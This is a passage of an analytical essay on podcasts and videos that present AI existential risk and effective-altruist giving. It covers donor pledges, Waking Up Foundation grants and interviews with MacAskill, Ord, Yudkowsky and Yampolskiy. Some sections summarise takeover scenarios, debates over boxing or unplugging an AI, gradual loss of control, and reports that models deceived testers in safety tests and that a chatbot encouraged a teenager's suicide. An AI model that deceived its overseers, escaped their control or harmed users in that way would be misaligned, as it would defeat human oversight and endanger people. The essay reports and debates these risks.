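A few wealthy donors could make any estimate based on averages inaccurate. Less than 1% of donors gave half of the money that Giving What We Can recorded from 2020 to 2022. If one of Harris's listeners later became very rich and cared mainly about AI, that person might give more to existential-risk work than all his other listeners combined.

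Many pledgers also stop giving, or at least stop reporting it. Whitfield found that only about 30% still recorded donations five years after they pledged. At that rate, about 180 of 600 people would still be recording theirs. The organisation encourages reporting but doesn't require it, so people who stop reporting haven't necessarily broken the pledge. But its surveys showed little sign that most of them were still donating.

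The earlier evaluation found that people who kept recording donations gave more each year, which made up for those who dropped out. Jeff, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the proportion still reporting didn't seem to level off at 30% and kept falling in the more recent groups. Whitfield's later analysis found that average giving per pledger declines, and the 2025 evaluation found faster attrition, though people who stay give more over time. The $15,000 estimate already accounts for dropouts, so it would be wrong to reduce it again by 70%. No published figures show whether Harris's listeners keep their pledges longer than other pledgers.

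### Donors who credit a podcast

Harris himself is the best-documented donor. He told MacAskill that their conversations had directly inspired both his own pledge and the app's. The app donates through the Waking Up Foundation, of which Harris is president, and the foundation's tax filings show where much of the money went. The table combines annual totals from Grantable's *Waking up Foundation* with individual grants from Granted AI's *Waking Up Foundation* and Cause IQ's *Waking Up Foundation*.

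| Year | All grants | Grants on AI, nuclear or biological risks | Main recipients of these grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,785,000 | $550,000 (31%) | AI Incident Database |
| 2023 | $1,325,000 | $826,000 (62%) | Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, SecureBio |
| 2024 | $704,700 | $400,000 (57%) | Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute |

The 2022 figure needs a caveat because the AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI has already caused harm, and most of these came nowhere near threatening humanity. The later grants are closer to existential risk. In 2023 the foundation gave $426,000 for nuclear weapons policy, $270,000 to SecureBio for research on preventing pandemics, and $130,000 for studying the safety of germicidal light. In 2024 it gave $300,000 to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute to reduce extreme risks from AI, and $100,000 for AI policy research and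 training. The table leaves out a 2024 grant of $250,000 to the research organisation RAND because the filing describes the grant's purpose only as public policy.

Excluding the AI Incident Database, the grants on these risks total about $1.2 million over two years. By the larger estimate, all the pledges together would send about the same amount to existential-risk work over decades, though that figure includes discounts and the grant total doesn't. Persuading Harris may therefore have raised as much for this work as persuading his audience. However, Harris had also interviewed Ord, Bostrom and Rob Reid about these dangers, and no public record links any grant to a particular guest.

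Harris has also continued to support global health. The foundation gave $180,000 in 2022 and another $50,000 in 2024 to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people. In a separate campaign called *100 Days of Giving*, the Waking Up app gave away $1 million by choosing a member at random each day to direct $10,000 to one of ten charities. The charities came from lists by effective altruist organisations.

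No other large donor or foundation seems to have publicly named a podcast as the reason it began to fund work on existential risk. Giving What We Can says that several pledgers who now give $1 million or more report that it affects how much they give, but its summary doesn't identify them, their causes or how they first heard of the pledge. Podcasts may also have influenced donors who haven't said so publicly, including those who give anonymously.

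### MacAskill's later interviews and recent pledges

MacAskill returned in August 2022 to discuss his book *What We Owe the Future*. This interview covered existential risk much more than the one about pledging, and Making Sense (2022) lists longtermism, unaligned AI and the difficulty of caring about future people among its subjects. In April 2024 he came back for Making Sense's *Sam Bankman-Fried & Effective Altruism* (2024), about the collapse of FTX and its effects on the movement. Giving What We Can doesn't appear to have published pledge estimates for either interview.

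MacAskill's next appearance on Making Sense, *EA, AI, and the End of Work*, came out on March 30, 2026. He and Harris discussed the movement's recovery after FTX, global health, pandemic preparedness and the risk that AI would concentrate power. Only 30 minutes were public, so MacAskill shared a link to the full episode on the Effective Altruism Forum.

MacAskill had collected figures for the interview on what the effective altruism movement had achieved over the previous ten years. By his account, effective global health charities had raised more than $2 billion since 2015 and saved over 300,000 lives, and campaigns against battery cages were sparing about 100 million hens a year. He had no similar number for AI or pandemics, and instead pointed to new research fields that would otherwise be much smaller. A host can tell listeners that $3,500 saves a child's life, but no comparable price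 exists for slightly reducing the chance of extinction. That may be another reason appeals for donations tend to raise money for health.

New pledges have recovered since 2023. Giving What We Can gained about 900 in 2024 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to Whitfield and the organisation's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026). It hoped for about 1,500 more in 2026. It now has more than 10,000 people with a full pledge and over $500 million in recorded donations.

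Podcasts don't seem to be the main source of this growth. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) attributes about 30% of 2025's new pledges to booths at effective altruism conferences and to partnerships with other organisations. At one conference in San Francisco in 2026, 50 people pledged in a single day, nine more than in Giving What We Can's first year. The organisation is also investing in long videos. Klijnstra, its chief growth officer, named Harris among the people who had shared a new one when it came out. No count of pledges from the March 2026 interview has appeared so far.

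## Researchers on The Tim Ferriss Show and The Ezra Klein Show

Tim Ferriss and Ezra Klein interview experts on many subjects, and existential risk comes up only now and then. Ferriss, an American author best known for the self-help book *The 4-Hour Workweek*, asks successful people about their habits and methods. Klein is a political journalist who mostly wants to know what governments could do. William MacAskill explained longtermism on both shows in the summer of 2022, shortly before his book *What We Owe the Future* came out.

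### Ferriss's audience and guests

Ferriss started The Tim Ferriss Show in 2014 and expected it to end after six episodes. According to Ferriss (2016), it had nearly 70 million downloads after 150 episodes, or about 470,000 per episode, and generally ranked first among business podcasts on iTunes. The total had passed 900 million by January 2023, and the show now advertises more than a billion. These are Ferriss's own figures, and they include files that nobody played. But even if only one download in ten led to someone hearing most of an episode, about 47,000 people heard a typical early one. By comparison, the 80,000 Hours show had about 41,000 subscribers as late as 2021.

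Ferriss seems to find many guests through people he knows. He discussed networking as a way to find new guests in Deviate's *Tim Ferriss*, an interview with the travel writer Rolf Potts about how to run a podcast. Having a new book also helps guests get on the show. MacAskill first appeared in November 2015, a few months after he published *Doing Good Better*, and returned in August 2022 with a book that Sam Harris and other former guests had endorsed. These two interviews are the show's clearest examples of discussions of existential risk.

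### How much of the time went to existential risk

The table uses the timestamps that The Tim Ferriss Show (2015, 2022) published with the two interviews. It leaves out the introductions and closing remarks.

| Subject | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and other threats | 13 minutes (9%) | 20 minutes (22%) |
| Future generations and how to help them | 8 minutes (6%) | 30 minutes (34%) |
| Habits, health and low mood | 19 minutes (14%) | 19 minutes (21%) |
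| Everything else | 96 minutes (71%) | 20 minutes (23%) |

Most of Ferriss's 2015 conversation with MacAskill was about charity, careers and MacAskill's life. AI came up after two hours and four minutes. They discussed it for about ten minutes, including whether the desire to make money would override safety, and spent a little over two minutes on the most underrated threat to humanity. Ferriss later recalled that MacAskill had been most worried about pathogens, four years before Covid-19.

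More than half of the 2022 interview was about the long-term future, but listeners again had to wait for it. Ferriss asked what longtermism was 34 minutes in, after questions about Dostoevsky, caffeine and MacAskill's back. They spent seven minutes on MacAskill's back pain, more time than he later had to explain how one ideology might come to rule the world permanently.

Some of the self-help was relevant, however. In *Will MacAskill of Effective Altruism Fame*, Ferriss worried that a list of ways to die would amount to "audio doomscrolling" and that even very competent listeners wouldn't act unless they believed they could change something. MacAskill replied that he thinks less about how bad a problem is than about how much difference a person can make to it. He also takes leaving the world no better or worse than he found it as his baseline, so any good he does is a bonus. A listener who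 found the subject paralysing would probably get more from this answer than from another estimate of the danger.

### What Ferriss got MacAskill to explain

MacAskill named AI, pandemics much worse than Covid-19, and a third world war as the main dangers, and put the chance of such a war in his lifetime at about one in three. Asked to rank them, he said he was most worried about AI over the next ten years, and about AI and war over the next fifty.

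MacAskill's case for worrying about AI began with economics. New ideas get harder to find, and growth has continued because more and more people look for them. If AI systems could do research, companies could add researchers as fast as they could add computers, and some of those researchers would work on better AI. He thought centuries of technological progress might then happen within a decade or so. This could make everyone rich, but it could also produce new pathogens or weapons before governments knew how to handle them.

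Ferriss asked which scenarios worried the experts most, and MacAskill gave two. In the first, AI systems with the wrong goals take control because people are in their way. In the second, the systems do exactly what they are told, and a small group uses them to take over the world. MacAskill connected the second to what he calls value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and lasts for an extremely long time. China's Han dynasty made Confucianism the state ideology, and it kept that status for about 2,000 years. Dictators eventually die, which gives their successors a chance to change course, but a dictator could hand his ideology to an AI that copies itself indefinitely, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

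MacAskill had compared the Mohists, philosophers in ancient China who helped defend besieged cities, to effective altruists. Ferriss jokingly asked when effective altruists would form a paramilitary squad to fight the machines. The joke led MacAskill to explain that some technologies favour attackers, as catapults did, and others favour defenders, as walls did. Researchers can try to develop the defensive kind first. His example in biology was far-UVC light, a narrow band of ultraviolet that may kill germs in a room without harming the people in it, though he said its safety and effectiveness needed more research. In AI, he wanted better ways to see how a model reaches its answers.

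Ferriss then raised his best objection, asking why people couldn't make sure they can always unplug AI, since it depends on physical equipment and electricity. MacAskill told him "your nose is pointed in a good direction" and said that ideas of this kind, such as keeping powerful systems off the internet and letting them only answer questions, made him more optimistic than many of his peers. People could also run a dozen systems that had no information about each other and ask each how to make the next generation safe. Some people would say that a system much cleverer than its owners could trick them through its answers alone, but MacAskill thought this unlikely and called it speculative.

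MacAskill's answer was more hopeful than the one Yudkowsky had given Harris about keeping an AI in a box, and Ferriss didn't mention that other researchers strongly disagreed. The answer is also less convincing now. It relied partly on language models only producing text, as they did in 2022, but companies have since connected them to the internet and used them as agents. Models have also deceived people in safety tests, although this doesn't show that one could fool a dozen careful examiners.

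Two listeners who commented on the episode asked why climate change wasn't on MacAskill's list, one of them from a part of Europe that had gone a month without rain. Ferriss didn't raise the question, though many of his listeners were probably wondering the same thing and a researcher who ranks AI above climate change should have an answer.

### Eight referrals

Giving What We Can recorded only eight people who said they had found it through Ferriss's podcast, while hundreds credited Harris. The obvious explanation is that Ferriss recommends too many things. His episodes carry about five minutes of advertising, and in 2015 the sponsors were an investment service and a shirt company. Giving What We Can's link was 23rd in the episode notes, below links about documentaries, posture and back pain. MacAskill made his request to the audience two hours and 23 minutes into the episode.

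However, Giving What We Can didn't start asking new members where they had heard of it until more than a year after the episode. The eight people therefore include only those who joined after that, and most listeners who act on an interview probably do so within weeks. If nine in ten of the people the interview persuaded had joined before the question was introduced, the total would be about 80. If 49 in 50 had, it would be about 400. Nobody knows which is closer, so the figure can't show that the interview failed.

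MacAskill also promoted other things besides the pledge. One listener commented under the episode that the career quiz on the 80,000 Hours website had suggested an economics PhD. Another was going back to the site "to do a little more work on me", and a third had been discussing effective altruism and some of the charities with the head of their company. A few comments are weak evidence, but they fit the show's audience, since people who come to Ferriss for advice on how to run their lives may be more interested in a careers website than in giving away a tenth of their income.

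It still seems likely that the interview produced fewer pledges per listener than Harris's did. Ferriss hadn't taken the pledge himself, and he was asking listeners to consider it alongside many other suggestions. One listener complained that his guests were starting to sound alike, adding that "Not everything has to be about Y combinator and philosophy and AI." (Y Combinator, a programme for start-ups, had accepted 80,000 Hours.) But the two shows differed in many other ways, so the number of recommendations can't explain the whole gap.

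Giving What We Can was easier to find in 2022. Its website came fourth in a list of nearly 80 links, although its pledge page was about 70th. MacAskill also gave more direct instructions. Listeners who didn't want to rearrange their lives could pledge 10% of their income and give to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. Others could read more, change career or go to an effective altruism conference. The 2022 interview made a much clearer appeal for existential-risk money than his 2020 conversation with Harris, which had relied mainly on bednets. No count of the resulting pledges or donations seems to exist.

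### Why Klein covers the subject

Klein co-founded the news site Vox in 2014 and started The Ezra Klein Show there two years later. In early 2021 he moved the podcast to The New York Times, where he also writes a column. The newspaper doesn't appear to have published an audience figure for the show. In StationLM's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025), a transcript of an episode of the AI podcast The Last Invention, the host calls Klein's show one of the ten biggest podcasts in the world but gives no source for the ranking.

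Klein seems to choose subjects more systematically than Ferriss does. Shortly after joining the Times, he contacted 80,000 Hours and offered to talk on its podcast about what effective altruism could teach journalists. He told Rob Wiblin that news organisations keep covering whatever they covered before. Tax policy has its own congressional committees, think tanks and lobbyists, who supply reporters with stories. AI had almost none of these in 2021, although Klein thought it would matter more than small changes in tax over the next 10 or 15 years. To correct for this, he asks effective altruists what they think is important, then asks himself whether he has a good excuse for not covering it.

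At Vox, Klein had already helped set up Future Perfect, a section that covers the news from a broadly effective altruist point of view and was initially funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. At the Times, he planned to book more guests for "big evergreen episodes" and for episodes that used the news to explore a larger idea. Existential risk suits both formats. But Klein didn't share all of the movement's priorities. He told Wiblin that the risk of AI killing everyone already got too much coverage compared with what AI might do over the next 20 years, because that risk makes such a good story.

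### Ord, Karnofsky and MacAskill

Klein interviewed Toby Ord on April 9, 2020, a few weeks into the first Covid-19 lockdowns. Klein connected existential risk to politics in the title of the 86-minute episode, Vox's *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020). The introduction used the pandemic as an example of a danger that everyone knew about but nobody wanted to consider. Experts had long expected a respiratory virus to spread around the world, but governments had done too little.

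The same introduction slightly misstates Ord's best-known number, giving a one in six chance that humanity will go "completely extinct" by the end of the century. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* is for all existential catastrophes over the next hundred years, not only extinction, so listeners could think him more pessimistic than he is.

The interview with Holden Karnofsky came out on October 5, 2021. Ezra's Bookshelf's *How to Do the Most Good* (2021) describes how Karnofsky, then at a hedge fund, wanted to know which charities saved the most lives for the money, couldn't find anyone who could tell him, and left to co-found GiveWell. The show notes link to his "Most Important Century" essays, which argue that AI could make this century decisive for the whole human future. The Ezra Klein Show's *How to Do the Most Good* warns that listeners probably won't agree with every prediction, and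 says that as the world gets stranger, people should be able to consider outlandish possibilities as well as obvious ones. A listener who trusts Karnofsky on charities has some reason to hear him out on AI, though his being right about charities is little evidence that he is right about AI.

MacAskill was interviewed in 2022. Kaleem posted the episode to the Effective Altruism Forum before *What We Owe the Future* was published. Klein's and Ferriss's listeners could hear the case for longtermism at about the same time.

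Klein had explained his main doubt about that case to Wiblin the year before. Wiblin wished that politicians would talk more about how good life could be in a few hundred years. Klein answered that such talk angers people who are out of work or haven't hugged their parents in a year. He referred to future generations as "the abstract posterity", a phrase he borrowed from the economist Larry Summers. He argued that politicians have to show concern for people's present troubles before asking them to think about their descendants, and he wanted plans that would do some good within five or ten years as well as in two hundred.

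Ferriss had much the same worry in his interview with MacAskill, and asked whether longtermism could appeal to self-interest. MacAskill brought up the film *Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children. No one in it dies early as a result, but he thought many projects would lose their point. Few scientists, for example, would work hard on a theory that nobody would be around to complete. This is a good answer for someone who wonders why their own work matters, but it does less for Klein's unemployed voter, who may agree with it and still want help with the rent.

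### How Klein tests an idea

Klein's argument with Wiblin about pandemic supplies illustrates his method, even though he was the guest. Wiblin wanted governments to let sellers charge much more for masks in an emergency, so that companies would have a reason to stockpile them in normal years and more people would have one when a pandemic arrived. Klein objected that a policy that causes overwhelming public anger is a bad policy, because the anger will damage other things its supporters care about. He also argued that governments could get the same result by agreeing in advance to buy masks at a set price.

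Wiblin had a strong reply to the second objection. Everyone had known for years that governments should stockpile masks, yet almost no government had stored enough. A private firm has to pay for storage every year and throw out expired stock, so it can break even only by charging very high prices in the rare pandemic year. Klein said that mask makers could have earned plenty at normal prices in 2020, but that doesn't explain why anyone would have paid for storage over the previous decade. Wiblin never really answered the first objection. He conceded that the idea was a political non-starter and said that this exasperated him as an economist.

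Many proposals for reducing existential risk would work if people behaved as their models assume, but the researchers who make them have often thought less about how voters or officials will react. Klein asks about this early in his interviews, which makes them useful to listeners who already accept that the danger is real and want to know which proposals could pass.

Klein's view of publicity should also worry researchers who want to be on his show. He told Wiblin that once an issue draws national political attention, the parties take sides and a law becomes harder to pass, though he admitted that he didn't think this was a healthy way for a democracy to work. President Obama deliberately left immigration reform to senators from both parties in his second term, and it passed the Senate but not the House. Congress overhauled a bitterly disputed education law in 2015 with hardly any public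 argument. If Klein is right, a popular episode about AI could win over thousands of listeners and still make legislation less likely.

### Yudkowsky on Klein's show

Eliezer Yudkowsky appeared on The Ezra Klein Show in the autumn of 2025, after he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a clip transcribed by StationLM, Klein asks why he thinks a misaligned AI is so likely to be catastrophic. Yudkowsky says this follows directly from the AI getting what it most wants, which is "not us living happily ever after".

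Klein's main objection was that current AI systems mostly do what people want, and that companies notice many of their mistakes, some of them terrible, and adjust the next version. If that continued as the systems improved, he argued, people might never face a powerful AI with completely alien goals. He asked why small, correctable errors should end the world.

Yudkowsky has an answer to Klein. If a more capable AI hid its aims, as he had warned on Harris's show, we could learn little about it from a long record of successful fixes on weaker systems. A goal that is nearly right can also be disastrous when a very powerful system pursues it to the limit. These systems didn't exist when the two men spoke, so a sceptic can fairly ask for evidence.

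By most accounts, this answer didn't come across clearly to listeners. Even admirers of Yudkowsky who discussed the episode online complained that he replied to direct questions with analogies, particularly to evolution. One pointed out that people who rarely think about natural selection don't find it an intuitive guide to how AI training goes wrong. Another said a friend who was a fan of Klein got lost. Several thought Klein's grounds for hope were sensible and that Yudkowsky seemed too dismissive to engage with them. But one listener, who had heard only part of the episode, was impressed with how well Yudkowsky presented his case.

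Yudkowsky also cited the case of a teenager whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself. He argued that nobody had programmed it to do so, which shows that companies don't fully control what their systems learn. But according to one listener, he didn't mention that the boy had died, which might well have seemed cold to someone hearing about the case for the first time.

Harris had given Yudkowsky two hours to build his argument step by step. Klein started from the objection an informed sceptic would make in 2025. Klein's approach was a better test of the argument, but it required a guest who could give the missing steps quickly and in plain language. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters blamed the format, since he does better with more time to fill in the background.

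### From extinction to policy

Klein explained his conclusions that December on The Last Invention. He takes the possibility of extinction seriously, but told the host that the best way to deal with it is to concentrate on something else. He doubts that an AI could make itself superintelligent overnight or within a few months, because the world has too much friction and the scenario depends on too many assumptions. He finds a slow loss of control much more plausible. Companies and governments would hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for good reasons, until nobody understood how large parts of society worked or could regain control of them.

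This is also an existential risk if people can never recover control, and it resembles MacAskill's worry about lock-in, but it suggests different work. Klein wants governments to start with problems that already exist, such as whether seven-year-olds should have AI companions. Hardly anyone thinks these companions should be unregulated, so a country that can't agree on rules for them has little chance of agreeing on superintelligence. He compared this approach to starting at the gym with hand weights instead of a record deadlift. His other priorities were testing new models for dangerous abilities, protecting AI companies from espionage, and preparing for job losses.

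He also used "alignment" in a political sense. He said the first alignment problem is that companies compete with each other, as do countries, and each wants to win before it thinks about what is good for humanity. Policymakers tell him they want AI to be fast, safe and American. They have decided that AI can be safe only if the United States gets it first, so they choose speed whenever it conflicts with safety. Even if an engineer solved every problem Yudkowsky described to Harris, the engineer's company could still skip the solution because it takes six months.

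The weak point in Klein's approach is timing. Rules about children's chatbots could give a regulator staff, experience and public support that it would need later, but it wouldn't learn from them how to tell whether a model is hiding its goals. If Yudkowsky is right that the decisive failure could come suddenly, a government that builds its strength over 20 years will be too late. Klein acknowledged that his argument depends on rejecting a fast takeoff.

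In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, Klein had suggested something more drastic. He thought "we're going to slow you down" was a losing message, but that Congress could require companies to explain how their systems reach decisions before releasing them. Nobody knew how to do this, so the rule would have stopped the leading systems of the time. Voters might support it because it sounds like an ordinary product standard. But the companies would certainly have recognised it as a ban in practice, and Klein's own account of how issues polarise suggests the dispute would soon have become public.

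### Whether officials were listening

There is more evidence of an audience in government for Klein than for most podcasters. Wiblin said when introducing Klein in 2021 that 40% of the incoming Biden administration followed him on Twitter. Vivek Murthy, Joe Biden's surgeon general, had been on Klein's show, and Ron Klain, the White House chief of staff, had written for Future Perfect years earlier about how badly prepared the country was for a pandemic. In 2025 the host of The Last Invention said that leading Democrats were asking Klein for advice.

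This is good evidence that officials know and respect Klein, but weak evidence that they heard any particular interview. Following someone on Twitter takes one click, and Klein joked that his 2.7 million followers were probably all bots. The Democrats who sought his advice did so after he and Derek Thompson wrote *Abundance*, which is largely about why homes, railways and clean energy have become so hard to build. Klain was worried about pandemics before Klein interviewed Ord. No official appears to have said publicly that an episode with Ord, Karnofsky, MacAskill or Yudkowsky changed their mind or affected a policy.

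Ferriss has also interviewed Murthy, so having a famous official as a guest doesn't show that a podcast influences policy. Ferriss's show probably reaches more founders and investors than civil servants, and some of those founders and investors could fund research or start a company.

### How the two hosts work

Both hosts prepare, but for different kinds of conversation. Ferriss had notes on MacAskill's favourite novels, and read out a passage MacAskill had sent him that compares humanity to a six-month-old baby with almost its whole life ahead. He also readily admits what he doesn't know. He asked what a quantitative anthropologist does and said he had never studied existentialism, which saves listeners from having to look these things up. Klein has reported on the subject for years and usually has his own opinion. He asks harder questions, but listeners may need to know more to follow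 the answers.

Ferriss rarely disagrees with a guest. In an hour and a half with MacAskill, he raised one serious objection, about the plug, and accepted the reply. He did not ask where MacAskill got his estimate of a one in three chance of world war. Klein would have been less likely to spend seven minutes on back pain, and he would probably have asked about the estimate.

Ferriss tells his guests that they have final cut, so they can speak freely and remove anything they regret. This suits personal stories, such as MacAskill's account of his depression. It is less suitable for testing an argument, because a guest could cut an answer that went badly. There is no sign that MacAskill did this, and very little else seems to have been cut, since the published transcript still includes his impression of an angry Scottish fitness instructor and a moment when Ferriss thought MacAskill had proposed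 wolves, rather than walls, as a defence against attack.

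## AI risk on large video podcasts

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, and within a few months the hosts of some of the biggest interview shows were asking guests whether AI would kill everyone. A few hosts had raised the subject before, usually as a curiosity about the distant future. By then, many of their viewers were using the technology, and the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had put a proposed pause in AI development in the news.

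The Lex Fridman Podcast, The Joe Rogan Experience, the Dwarkesh Podcast and The Diary of a CEO have all spent hours on AI risk. None of their hosts works for an organisation that tries to reduce existential risk. The table lists the best-known interviews, but each show has done others.

| Show | Guests who warned of serious danger | Guests who doubted it, or doubted that AGI was near |
|---|---|---|
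| Lex Fridman Podcast | Max Tegmark (April 2018, early 2021, April 2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky (March 2023), Roman Yampolskiy (June 2024) | Steven Pinker (October 2018), Marc Andreessen (June 2023), Yann LeCun (March 2024) |
| The Joe Rogan Experience | Nick Bostrom (September 2019), Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin (December 2023), Yampolskiy (July 2025) | Andreessen (July 2023) |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Yudkowsky (April 2023), Paul Christiano (October 2023), Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander (April 2025) | François Chollet (June 2024), Richard Sutton (September 2025) |
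| The Diary of a CEO | Mo Gawdat (June 2023), Geoffrey Hinton (June 2025), Yampolskiy (September 2025), Stuart Russell (December 2025) | Amjad Masad, in a debate (2025) |

Large video podcasts have far larger audiences than the specialist shows. According to *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal*, The Diary of a CEO had 50 million monthly listeners at the end of 2024, making it the second-biggest host-led show in the world after Rogan's. The World Economic Forum's profile of its host, *Steven Bartlett*, lists more than 13 million YouTube subscribers and 60 million listens and views a month. These totals include episodes on unrelated subjects such as dieting and divorce.

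### Fridman's first guest

Max Tegmark was the first guest on Fridman's podcast. The show was then mainly about AI, and Fridman was an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark is a professor. Tegmark was therefore a natural choice regardless of Fridman's views on extinction risk.

When Max Tegmark returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2021, Fridman used the introduction to the episode, *Max Tegmark*, to explain why he wanted to cover AI risk. He said that most machine learning researchers spend little time on it because current algorithms seem useful but dumb. He called this attitude dangerous and uninspiring, and compared it to that of a lobster in a pot of slowly warming water.

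Tegmark argued that day that automation had so far done harm because people trusted systems they didn't understand, not because machines had turned evil. His argument didn't depend on superintelligence. Boeing put a simple automated system into the 737 Max that the company understood less well than it thought, and many people died. The trading firm Knight Capital switched on new software and lost about $10 million a minute for 44 minutes. Neural networks are harder to understand than either system, because engineers can train them to get good results with little idea of why they work.

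Tegmark's remedy was to train a network first and then use other AI techniques to turn it into something people can read. His group had tested this on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. For each equation, the program was given only a table of numbers the equation had produced. It trained a network to imitate the equation, then searched the network for patterns that would let it break the problem into simpler ones. It recovered all 100 equations. Tegmark thought the method would work more widely because people do something similar. Any child can learn to catch a thrown object, and Galileo found a formula for its path. But each table in the test came from a short formula, and nobody knows whether there is a short description of how a chatbot produces its text.

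Two years later, guests were asking for much more than neural networks that people could understand. In March 2023, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being shut in a box connected to the internet of an alien civilisation whose members think extremely slowly. This was meant to show viewers how much a fast-thinking AI could do before its keepers noticed. Tegmark returned two weeks later to argue for halting development of more powerful systems.

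Fridman has given opponents comparable time. Pinker, who considers the fears overblown, was his third guest. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that AI will improve gradually, that engineers will build in safeguards as they go, and that machines won't want to dominate people because that urge comes from our evolution as a social species. Yudkowsky would answer with the instrumental convergence argument he had given Harris, which doesn't require any such urge. Viewers of both interviews would hear strong statements of opposite views, but neither man had to answer the other.

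### Patel as the opponent

Dwarkesh Patel, who started his show in 2020 as a student, goes into more technical detail than the other three and often argues the other side. He debated Yudkowsky for about four hours in April 2023. Patel suggested that a system trained on human writing might end up thinking in fairly human ways. Yudkowsky replied that a system can learn to predict people without becoming like them, much as a sober actor can play a drunk.

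Patel also interviewed Chollet and Sutton, who are sceptical about language models. A listener later urged 80,000 Hours to invite them, among other sceptics. If they are right, the danger may be further away, whereas LeCun claims it is imaginary. Kokotajlo and Alexander chose Patel's show to explain the *AI 2027* scenario when they released it, so viewers could hear him question a detailed forecast before most other people had read it.

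### Yampolskiy's near-certainty

Rogan's guests had talked about AI for years before ChatGPT. Elon Musk told him in 2018 that he had tried to persuade people to slow down and that it had been futile. Bostrom came on a year later, but he and Rogan spent much of the interview on Bostrom's idea that we may be living in a computer simulation. Rogan seems to follow his own curiosity, which doesn't always lead to the main argument.

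Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has since made the case for extinction risk on three of the four shows. He told Fridman that controlling a superintelligent system is like building a perpetual motion machine. Developers can fix ordinary software after it fails, he argued, but a superintelligence would have to avoid every catastrophic error for as long as it existed, even as it changed and people tried to misuse it, because nobody would get a second chance.

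The conclusion depends on whether the yearly risk falls. If it stays at 5%, the chance of surviving a century is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6%, which is close to Yampolskiy's pessimism. If it starts at 5% but halves every five years as engineers learn, the chance is about 60%. Yampolskiy thinks the risk can't fall far enough because control is impossible in principle, but most researchers who worry about AI don't accept this. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten.

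Viewers are more likely to hear high estimates of AI risk than low ones. VladTV, a video site best known for hip-hop, put "99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity" in the title of its June 2026 interview *AI Safety Expert Roman Yampolskiy*. A guest who puts the chance at one in ten gives a producer a less dramatic title. Because the same few guests go from show to show, someone who watches several shows could easily mistake Yampolskiy's estimate for a typical one.

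Bartlett's show has focused more on warnings about AI than Fridman's or Patel's. His long solo interviews on AI have mostly been with people like Hinton, Yampolskiy and Russell, though his 2025 debate about AI agents included Masad, the fairly optimistic head of the coding company Replit, alongside more worried guests.

### What video changes

Someone who downloads a podcast has usually chosen the show, but YouTube also recommends interviews to people who have never heard of the host or guest, based on what they and similar viewers have watched. This lets a researcher reach a truck driver or nurse who would never subscribe to a podcast on existential risk. These viewers can leave with one click, so the title and thumbnail have to interest them within the first few seconds.

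On September 4, 2025, Bartlett released a 90-minute interview, The Diary Of CEO's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2025), with a title advertising "The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030" and proof that we live in a simulation. The possibility that AI could end humanity appeared only in the description, alongside the loss of 99% of jobs, global collapse and a third world war. This framing probably enlarges the audience, because many people who would skip a video about human extinction worry about their jobs, and some will stay for the rest. Others will come away with the claim about jobs, which could prove wrong in 2030 regardless of whether the warning about extinction is right.

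This packaging is mostly deliberate. The company behind the show credits its rise partly to caring about "the tiniest little details" and testing more than its competitors. YouTube lets channels show different titles and thumbnails to different viewers and keep whichever does best. The team behind 80,000 Hours' AI in Context films also found this testing crucial. The tests measure whether people click or keep watching, but not whether they come away with an accurate idea of the risk.

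When a show releases clips, its editors select again from an interview they already chose to publish. In May 2026 The Diary Of A CEO released *Most Replayed Moment* (2026), a 37-minute cut of the Yampolskiy interview. Judging by its title and description, the clip was mostly about which jobs AI will replace, with a question at the end about whether it is too late to regain control. If the editors chose it by what people replayed, the audience was more interested in work than in extinction. Like Harris's free previews, a clip can leave out steps that the argument needs.

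Short clips reach more people than full interviews, but most viewers don't finish them. Michaël Trazzi, who makes the interview show The Inside View, also posts excerpts from other people's interviews on TikTok. His most popular one had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 (0.8% of views) followed his account. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* argues that such clips can be worthwhile if few others make them and if their viewers wouldn't otherwise find the long version. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel AI Species, decided against short videos because their makers have little influence over their audience. He said advertisers pay ten to a hundred times less per view for short clips than for long videos.

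Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that a researcher's resignation post about AI extinction risk got more than 100 million views. That is more than all the listens and views Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO, gets in a typical month, but a reader could finish the post, or scroll past it, in much less time than an episode takes.

### The quality-adjusted viewer minute

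In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare such different videos on one scale in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They wanted to do for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health, and began with YouTube because its data were easiest to get. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects, and Abramovitch helps distribute its money. Chen said AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and he wanted better estimates of what they achieved.

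Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give the total minutes that people watched, and the other three are weights that somebody has to judge:

- **Audience** is 1 for a person picked at random from the whole world and higher for viewers with more influence or more useful skills. Abramovitch expected most values to be between 1 and 10, but suggested that an audience consisting only of the US president might deserve a billion.
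- **Fidelity** measures how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a British YouTuber who explains AI safety. If someone would give up two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.5.
- **Message** runs from 1, for exactly what the judge wants viewers to hear, to −1 for the opposite.

The study divides the total by the cost to get a score per dollar. It counts the value of unpaid work as a cost and subtracts any advertising income.

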